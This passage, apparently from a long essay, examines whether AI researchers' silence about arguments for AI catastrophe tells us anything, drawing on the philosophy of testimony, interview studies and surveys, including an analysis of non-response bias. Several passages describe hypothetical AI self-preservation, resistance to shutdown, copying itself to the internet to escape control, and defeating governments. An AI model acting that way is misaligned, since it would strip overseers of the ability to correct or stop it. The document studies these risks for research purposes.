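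Joshi goes further, arguing that experts must reply in public because otherwise nobody can see that they can. He thinks scientists need this assurance too, because each is an expert in only a tiny area and must take the rest of science on trust.

Levy replies that the argument proves too much. If people can't distinguish a good objection from a bad one, they can't distinguish a good answer from an impressive evasion either. Public replies would then do nothing to restore their trust. Levy's alternative borrows from Goldberg: people may dismiss an unanswered objection if they are justified in believing that experts would have dealt with it had it been any good. This requires them to be justified in believing three things:

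1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have changed it.
3. If expert opinion had changed, they would have heard.

We can treat the AI risk argument as an objection to the view that companies can safely keep building more capable AI. Joshi's principle would then mean that people have no good reason to trust researchers who hold that view until those researchers answer the argument. Levy's principle would allow the researchers to ignore the argument if they are reliable judges of such things.

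Proponents face the same test when they claim expertise. Yampolskiy's catalogue is the kind of public reply Joshi asks for, but some of its answers miss the point. A reader who couldn't see that would have gained only the impression that experts had dealt with the objections. Levy seems to be right that replies alone can't create trust, though they help readers who can follow at least part of the argument.

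### Does machine learning have experts on this question?

Levy's first condition is that experts reliably find and address the objections that deserve an answer. Machine learning researchers do this well for many technical claims, since they can rerun an experiment and check the result. They have had less practice with the AI risk argument. Most respondents in Field's survey didn't know what instrumental convergence was. A community can rely on a few members to examine an argument for everyone else, but few machine learning researchers have published such an examination.

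Levy thinks that anyone justified in regarding a group of experts as reliable is also justified in accepting the first two conditions. That is reasonable for climate science, but applying it to AI catastrophe assumes that machine learning researchers are reliable judges of the danger, which is what people are arguing about.

People usually recognize experts by their records, such as publications and successful predictions. Machine learning researchers have such records on how to train models and what current models can do. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens when a superhuman system tries to take power from governments, because it has never happened. That includes AI safety researchers, though they have spent more time on the subject. So machine learning has experts on parts of the argument, but neither field has shown that it has experts on all of it.

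A lack of rebuttals is therefore better evidence for some premises than for others. If training plainly could not give a system goals its designers did not intend, thousands of people would be well placed to notice, and some of them would probably have said so. It is much less clear who would have noticed a mistake in the claim that superhuman systems could defeat governments and armies. Critics before 2023 seldom examined that claim, so the premise with the fewest rebuttals was also the one for which a lack of rebuttals was the weakest evidence.

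Levy's second condition makes it harder to dismiss the argument by appealing to experts, because experts haven't agreed that it is worthless. Over half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. That doesn't show that the argument persuaded them, since they may have had other reasons to worry.

The third condition is the easiest to meet, at least for large changes. If most leading AI researchers publicly abandoned or adopted the belief that AI might cause extinction, newspapers would report it. But Levy warns that news coverage leaves out fine details. A person who watches a video claiming that the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, instead of 2.5 to 4, can't dismiss it by assuming that the news would have reported such a revision.

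A careful rebuttal often concerns a detail that newspapers rarely report. Suppose researchers came to agree that instrumental convergence was weaker than proponents had thought, but were still worried for other reasons. Few newspapers would mention the change, and most readers would go on believing that nobody had answered the argument.

Levy also concedes that coverage depends on how reliable the experts and the news are, which the people relying on them may be unable to tell. Someone who uses coverage to dismiss a good objection to bad science may feel exactly like someone who uses it to dismiss a bad objection to good science. Both a confident machine learning researcher and a confident believer in AI catastrophe could be dismissing good objections in this way.

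### Silence as acceptance

In separate work on conversation, Goldberg argues that when someone hears an assertion without objecting, observers may normally assume that the listener accepts it. On this view, conversation is cooperative, and a listener who silently rejects a claim risks misleading everyone else. Goldberg allows exceptions when the exchange is not really a conversation or when the listener has a stronger reason to keep quiet.

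Lackey replies in *Silence and Objecting* that the exceptions are too common to be treated as exceptions. People have a limited supply of objections that others will take seriously, so they save them. Colleagues let things pass at meetings for this reason, as parents do with teenagers. Some people come from cultures that discourage open disagreement, and many are tired or distracted. Observers usually can't tell which explanation applies.

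Lackey's main objection is that speaking up is much riskier for some people than for others. A junior academic who challenges a senior colleague may risk their career, whereas the senior colleague has little to lose and a better chance of being heard. Lackey concludes that people with more status often have a stronger duty to object.

Goldberg has since defended a slightly different principle, that observers may assume a silent listener does not reject what was said. Klieber argues in *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024) that this principle also fails as a general rule, because silence sometimes doesn't communicate assent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies.

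Even if Goldberg's principle were correct, it would justify very little about AI risk, because a book addressed to the public doesn't put every computer scientist in conversation with its author. The principle fits direct exchanges better, such as LeCun's 2019 Facebook thread with Russell and Bengio. If someone in such a thread drops a point, the others have some reason to think that person has no answer, although people also leave online arguments because they are tired of them.

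Lackey's point that objecting is riskier for some people than for others helps show whose silence is informative. A doctoral student who hopes to work for an AI company may have reasons to avoid the subject, whichever side they favour. A famous professor with a secure job can publish a rebuttal at little risk and expect people to read it, so the professor's silence is more surprising. But several of the best-known doubters, including LeCun and Steven Pinker, have spoken often. At least until recently, they mostly hadn't answered the replies to them in detail, which doesn't show that they accept the argument.

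### When a missing argument counts against a claim

Silence may also suggest that no good rebuttal exists. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower the probability that the claim is true. They adapted the proof from earlier work on physics, which showed that a theory can gain support when scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail.

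The proof needs a few assumptions. The person must be unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist. A larger number must make it more likely both that the claim is true and that people have found one of the arguments. Finally, if the person knew the exact number, learning that nobody had found one yet would not further change their confidence in the claim.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that three good rebuttals to the AI risk argument exist or that none do. The reader puts the chance that the argument is flawed at 90% if the rebuttals exist and 40% if they don't, which makes 65% overall. If experts had an even chance of finding at least one of the three rebuttals, assuming they exist, then their failure to find any should lower the reader's estimate to about 57%.

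Eva and Hartmann discuss the obvious objection that the same reasoning can support the opposite claim. A doubter can point out that after two decades proponents still have no argument that persuades most informed critics, and can count that as evidence against the risk. They agree that a person who considers the missing arguments on only one side is usually ignoring relevant evidence.

They allow an exception for cases in which only one side needs arguments. The philosopher N. R. Hanson (not the economist who debated Yudkowsky) thought this was true of claims that something exists. Nobody needs a special argument against green goblins, because the lack of any reason to believe in them is enough. Neither side of the AI debate can claim this exception without first showing that its view should be the default. Some doubters may see a superintelligence that takes over the world the same way they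 see goblins, but the prediction that people would stay in control of machines more capable than themselves also needs support.

The proof also assumes that experts are more likely to find a rebuttal when more exist, which is true only if somebody looks for one. In the example above, experts had a 50% chance of finding one of the three rebuttals. If they had hardly looked and the chance had been only 5%, their failure would lower the reader's figure from 65% to 64%.

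## Why do unconvinced AI researchers not write replies?

Why a researcher rejects the argument for AI catastrophe is a separate question from why they haven't published their reasons, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. A researcher might reject the argument because they think advanced AI is a century away. They could begin a rebuttal with that reason, but it doesn't explain why they never wrote one. A lack of time would explain that, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

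AI researchers' reasons for being unconvinced are fairly well documented, but there is less evidence about why they don't write replies. Most of it comes from remarks in interviews, newsletters and blog posts.

### What researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Five were recommended experts, and Gates chose the other 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates (2022) said in a talk that the invitations did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about them. The invitations offered payment, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied. Those who did were mostly sociable people with time to spare, or people who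 wanted the money.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that the researchers Gates interviewed were split on two claims. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

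Some doubters expected normal AI development to solve the first problem, or thought companies would find the faults in testing before release. Others pointed out that people's values conflict too. The most common objections to the second claim were that nobody would design a system with such incentives, and that people or other AIs would supervise it. About a fifth of all interviewees thought humanity would never build AI with general human abilities, usually because they didn't see how current progress would lead to it. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about misuse.

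Gates often argued back. When people said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system as intelligent as a person might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. When people said human intelligence was too special to reproduce, Gates answered that evolution had produced it, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. Of the 30 people who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine eventually estimated when it might. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, though Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

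Gates was arguing for one side, with researchers who had not prepared and had nobody to help them, so the interviews don't show that doubters' objections fail under questioning. They do show that many researchers had objections ready, mostly the arguments that first come to mind, which are the outermost of Gowers's layers. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and most had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years. To turn their objections into careful rebuttals, they would first have had to learn the standard replies.

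### Field's nine statements

Field based the survey on these interviews, using a language model to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts and reworking the most common ones into nine statements. The two studies therefore cannot independently confirm which objections matter most. The table's last three columns show average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

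| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
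| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

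Field found that the answers formed two clusters and named them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who saw future AIs as tools without goals also tended to think the risks were overstated, believe an off switch would work, and want AGI sooner. Other respondents expected AIs to develop drives of their own and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are tendencies, and many people held some beliefs from each cluster.

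The averages for safety researchers rest on fewer than ten people, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey and included Field. These researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect AI systems to have drives for self-preservation, but far less likely to trust that people could switch the systems off. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, the two sides would disagree less about whether AI systems will resist control than about whether people could control them anyway.

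### Are doubters uninformed?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. The main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it.

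Respondents who were more familiar with the idea were less likely to believe that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (–0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was stronger for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew that subject, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

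But researchers can have an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least one respondent in seven accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name.

The correlation could also arise because people who found the argument implausible stopped reading about it early. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so doubters could use Field's reasoning to argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand it, but that conclusion would be hasty.

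An experiment would be better evidence, and Field's survey included a small one. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against ignorance as the main cause, but the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, after the passages.

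Gates's longer conversations seem to have had more effect, which suggests that information sometimes matters. But a "lasting effect" on someone's beliefs could mean they became either more or less convinced. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) also found that people who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, though the relationship was weak. Researchers who accepted both claims had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written, and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates called the analysis messy and didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Still, the results don't support the idea that the most accomplished researchers were the ones who saw flaws in the argument.

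Ignorance is therefore probably part of the explanation, but we can't tell from Field's data how large a part. It better explains why doubters don't write *careful* rebuttals, since they can't answer standard replies they have never read.

### A higher standard of evidence

Some doubters understand the argument but distrust the kind of reasoning it uses. On this account, machine learning researchers expect a surprising conclusion to rest on experiments, and they give little weight to a chain of plausible steps about machines that don't exist yet. One of Field's respondents complained that a passage contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future. Several of Gates's interviewees said they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems before becoming interested in working on it. In 2022 Gates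 agreed that no current system had shown an incentive to avoid shutdown.

Proponents answer that a cautious prediction is different from a cautious decision. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, mostly in heavy trucks. Proponents think AI researchers should reason like the engineer, because conclusive evidence of a catastrophe may come too late to help.

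The example is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter, because engineers know that trucks exist and that overloaded bridges fall down. Someone who gives no weight to speculative arguments may not believe that AI catastrophe is a known kind of risk, and caution about every imaginable danger would stop most research. The two sides would have to agree on how much an untested argument can prove before they could agree on how cautious to be.

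This conservatism also helps explain why doubters' replies are short. A doubter whose only objection is a lack of evidence can state it in one sentence. A longer reply would have to argue about premises that the doubter thinks nobody can yet assess.

### Reasons for not writing

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng went to more trouble than most. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, June 2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He respected some of the people who thought it could, so he promised to talk to a few of them and report back. He reported back that autumn in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He had found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", and thought that answering them was like trying to prove a negative, such as that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us.

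Ng's complaint is partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues also found no agreed version of the argument to answer. But a careful rebuttal only has to cast doubt on one step in the argument, not prove that catastrophe is impossible. After months of asking around, Ng wrote about two paragraphs on the argument itself. He mentioned bioweapons and accidental extinction, but not the claim that AI systems would resist being switched off.

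Other people think a reply would waste their time. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2023) that spending all our time debating extinction by a superintelligence was "an absurd use of our time". He wanted to discuss more immediate risks, such as convincing fake accounts on social media. Gomez had a commercial interest in the subject, but people without one may feel the same way. According to Ng, the computer scientist Chris Manning thinks a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers are busy building useful software and believe the risks can be managed. Many researchers also assume someone else is dealing with the problem, according to Shermohammed and Gates.

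It is harder to find direct evidence that researchers stay quiet because a rebuttal would not help their careers. Gates said people "aren't incentivised" to think 50 years ahead. Interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment often said it wasn't their problem and they had other research priorities. These remarks make the explanation plausible, but they are about studying the risk, and writing one critical paper might be easier than changing fields.

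Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho told VentureBeat in 2023 that he was disappointed with US Senate hearings on AI because they had produced so few proposals for dealing with current harms. The linguist Emily Bender goes further and rejects the question. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender 2026), she was mainly responding to AI enthusiasts, who she said "don't get to set the terms of debate", but she also rejected the framing she thinks they share with people who fear catastrophe. Lack of time clearly doesn't explain why she and the sociologist Alex Hanna don't answer the argument step by step. They wrote a book about AI together, and in May 2026 they devoted an hour of their podcast to a senator's panel on extinction risk, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

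Offering money has not helped much either. In *Bounty available*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a proponent offered Bender and like-minded critics between $20 and $100 each for their arguments against the risk itself, rather than their views on the people who worry about it. The post records one response, from the writer Émile Torres, who recommended their own book. A commenter pointed out that Torres thinks the risk of extinction is real. The sum was small, and critics who object to arguing on other people's terms had little reason to accept the proponent's.

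Even people who enjoy arguing may doubt that another exchange would help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined to answer Scott Alexander's criticism of their work point by point. They thought he had mostly talked past them, and that they would probably do the same to him. For example, Alexander thinks the question of whether AI could improve itself is crucial. They had barely discussed it, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, where better designs can't remove them. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Pinker also refused a public debate with Alexander, and Chollet had complained of insults in 2017. But all of these critics had already published their views, so the prospect of a hostile or endless exchange may deter second and third replies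 more than first ones.

### Does a reply make an argument respectable?

A worry related to Bender's refusal to accept other people's terms is that refuting a bad argument makes it look worth discussing. American legal scholars argued openly about this in early 2026, in response to President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, which many of them thought plainly unconstitutional. In *Birthright Citizenship and the Politics of Constitutional Law (Part III)*, Drall and Moyn (2026) warned that scholars who refuted the legal case for the restriction were helping its supporters, who only needed the question to look open.

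Keith Whittington, one of the scholars they had criticized, replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *On Scholarly Engagement* that academics have much less power to keep ideas out of public life than his critics assumed. Two supporters of the theory had made their case in the *New York Times* before other scholars engaged with them. Whittington doesn't have time to answer most bad ideas, but thinks scholars should sometimes answer those that have already gained influence. Evan Bernick, who had also published a refutation, agreed. Segall (2026), in *Broccoli, Birthright Citizenship, and How to Confront Terrible Constitutional Arguments*, quotes him as saying he engaged "precisely because I saw that they were being taken seriously".

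By that reasoning, AI researchers had a better excuse for silence in 2010 than they have now. Since the extinction statement of 2023, ignoring the argument can no longer keep it from being seen as respectable. The comparison with the citizenship order is imperfect, because judges had to rule on the order and might have welcomed a scholarly excuse to uphold it. No court will rule on whether AI will kill everyone, though legislators may still take a long debate among experts as a sign that the danger is serious.

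### Which reasons make silence informative?

Several of these reasons would keep researchers quiet whether or not the argument is sound. A rebuttal may do little for someone's career, take time from other work, draw attention away from present harms or start an endless exchange. In the earlier illustration, half of the flaws that experts found reached the reader, and silence raised the probability that the argument was sound from 10% to 12.5%. If these pressures prevented four out of five careful rebuttals, including the mistaken ones, the reader would have a 98% chance of seeing no rebuttal if the argument was sound and a 94% chance if it was flawed. Silence would then raise the probability only to about 10.4%.

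Unlike the other reasons, vagueness and the fear of lending legitimacy depend partly on how good the argument is. A vague argument is hard to refute, but it gives readers less reason to believe its conclusion. If experts mostly don't reply to arguments that look absurd, their silence is slight evidence against the argument, as it is with amateur theories of physics.

Silence would support the argument if researchers had looked hard for a flaw, found none and kept quiet about it. None of the people above gives that as a reason, though few would want to admit it, and some who had that experience would now be convinced. Some people Gates interviewed changed their minds when pressed, which hints at this explanation. But most of his interviewees had not heard of AI alignment, so their earlier silence is hardly evidence that they had looked for a flaw.

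## What do researchers who stay silent believe?

Few AI researchers have published anything about whether AI could destroy humanity, so the written debate shows the opinions of a small and unusual group. Surveys reach many of the others. They are anonymous and take minutes to answer, so most of the reasons for not writing a rebuttal don't apply. But most researchers ignore surveys too, and those who answer may think differently from those who don't.

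### A median of 5%

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The survey took about 16 minutes, and respondents could claim $50.

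Each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction, chosen at random. Almost everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
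| The chance of the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance of an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the five-way question, one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

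In the second row, the median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI of any kind. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a gap between large random groups. Mentioning a cause probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

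Other changes in wording can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that a person who means one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a good reply to the idea that the 5% answers are disguised zeros, but people may still write "5%" simply because they think something is unlikely and don't want to dismiss it.

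AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. The one result to appear since then is Alexander's figure that over half gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so this figure doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. The 2023 survey is still the usual benchmark. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 AI models the first question in the table and compares their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers.

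### Their greatest worry

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 3,718 people answered this question, and that only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

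O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. But the 3.4% depends partly on how they sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, points out that a larger group (4.0% of the answers) worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Smaller categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these categories add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. So worries of this broad kind were perhaps as common as worries about malicious use, but only a small minority had them.

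These results are compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry most about misinformation, which they are sure AI will spread. Many of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey probably think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

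The two surveys are still in some tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and a proponent could fairly ask why anyone who believed that estimate would worry more about fake news. Some researchers may think the danger is real but too distant to trouble them. They may also, like most people, not worry in proportion to expected deaths. Or they may have given the 5% figure because they were asked for one, without believing it enough to affect how they think about AI. The last explanation would make the AI Impacts figure less impressive, but it wouldn't show that researchers consider extinction impossible.

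The two teams have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace objects that O'Donovan's team reported no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't answer, was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and had a response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give the rate as 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people they had invited.

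### The people who refused

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer.

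The complaint about assumptions applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three extinction questions, which a sceptic could have answered with 0%. However, a sceptic who thinks collecting such numbers does harm has a reason not to answer at all, and each such refusal makes the published average higher than a 0% answer would have.

Some people stay away for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. Some critics do take part. The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven answered the survey but later regretted it, because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen.

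An earlier survey had met the same resistance. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups. Dafoe and Russell later used the results to argue against Etzioni. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, was among those who refused to answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was a waste of time.

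Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents were more sceptical. But three answers are weak evidence. The other 25 people had ignored several requests, and the three who answered may well have been the least hostile. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the expected dates, not the estimates of danger.

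Their own figures contain a better clue. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, the group most committed to building human-level AI, had by far the highest response rate and gave the highest estimates of danger.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
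| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

Müller and Bostrom put the overall mean at 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%. This corrects only for differences between the groups. If, within each group, the people who ignored the questionnaire were also less worried than those who answered, the true figure would be lower still.

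### How wide could the range be?

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't answer a survey differ from those who do. The simplest way to see how large it could be is to assume nothing about those who didn't answer.

In the 2023 survey, 37.8% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run effect. 15% of the people invited responded, so those who gave such an answer were about 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.378). If every non-respondent would have given a lower number, the true share is that 6%. If every non-respondent would have given 10% or more, adding the remaining 85% brings the true share to 91%. The highest share in the survey was 51.4%, on the question about losing control of AI, and the same calculation gives a range from 8% to 93%. The median answer among everyone invited could be anything from 0% to 100%, because most of them didn't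 respond.

The London survey does no better by this standard. Only 3.7% of the researchers invited answered the question about their greatest worry, so the share of all invited researchers who worry most about existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

Nobody thinks the extremes are likely, but the exercise shows that almost everything we conclude about the silent majority comes from assumptions about non-respondents. It is better to state those assumptions openly.

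Some non-respondents may have refused because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 people used it, and two of them feared that such research would have bad effects, such as building support for slowing AI down or drawing attention away from other problems. Grace guesses that refusals of this kind might make up a tenth of all non-responses, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If they do, and if all these people would have given less than 10% while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the shares fall only slightly, to 35% and 47%.

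A harsher assumption is that worried researchers were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. If *p* is the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, the true share is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). With *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.378, the true share is 0.378 / (0.378 + 1.244), or 23%.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Extremely bad long-run effect | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control |
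|---|---|---|
| They resemble respondents | 38% | 51% |
| A tenth refused because of their views, and all of those would give less than 10% | 35% | 47% |
| Worried researchers were twice as likely to answer | 23% | 35% |
| Worried researchers were three times as likely to answer | 17% | 26% |
| They could hold any view | 6–91% | 8–93% |

*The figures are the shares of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance.*

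Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as other researchers, at least one researcher in six would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. So it is very hard to defend the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

The famous median is much less secure. Asked about AI's long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad. If these respondents were just 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as researchers who see a lower chance, fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more, and the true median would be lower than the published one.

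### How likely is a bias of that size?

Grace and colleagues took the sensible precaution of describing the subject in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. According to AI Impacts, around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. That is roughly 500 people, or under 3% of those invited, so Dietterich's way of refusing was probably rare. But others may never have opened the survey because they recognized the organizers' names or remembered earlier surveys.

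The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average researcher, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. No group's response rate differed from the average by as much as a factor of two, but the differences are large enough that it would not be surprising if response rates also varied by a factor of 1.4 with people's opinions.

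Earlier surveys suggest something similar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found that respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) ruled out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, but not from others, such as opinions of AI risk, which can't be looked up in public records for non-respondents.

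It's unclear which way these gaps bias the results. Academics and people in industry gave the same median of 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, but were less likely to answer, which would make the survey understate researchers' worry. Eminent researchers may be more sceptical than others, though in Gates's interviews the people who accepted the main claims tended to be slightly more accomplished.

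Grace's best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman AI. These people are unlikely to have filled in a survey because they feared extinction, so their answers are strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't create the result. They are weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add the missing sceptics.

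### Groups that chose to take part

Some other groups gave much higher figures, which shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 audience members answered a version of the first AI Impacts question before and after the event. Their median answer was 50% before the talk, ten times the researchers' figure, and 70% afterwards. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers somewhat. But most of the gap between them and the researchers presumably arose because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend.

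AI safety leaders fall between the two. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. Many had made their careers in the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Their median doesn't represent the view of AI researchers in general, but it is a useful measure of how far the views of the people who write most about the risk are from those of the people who write nothing.

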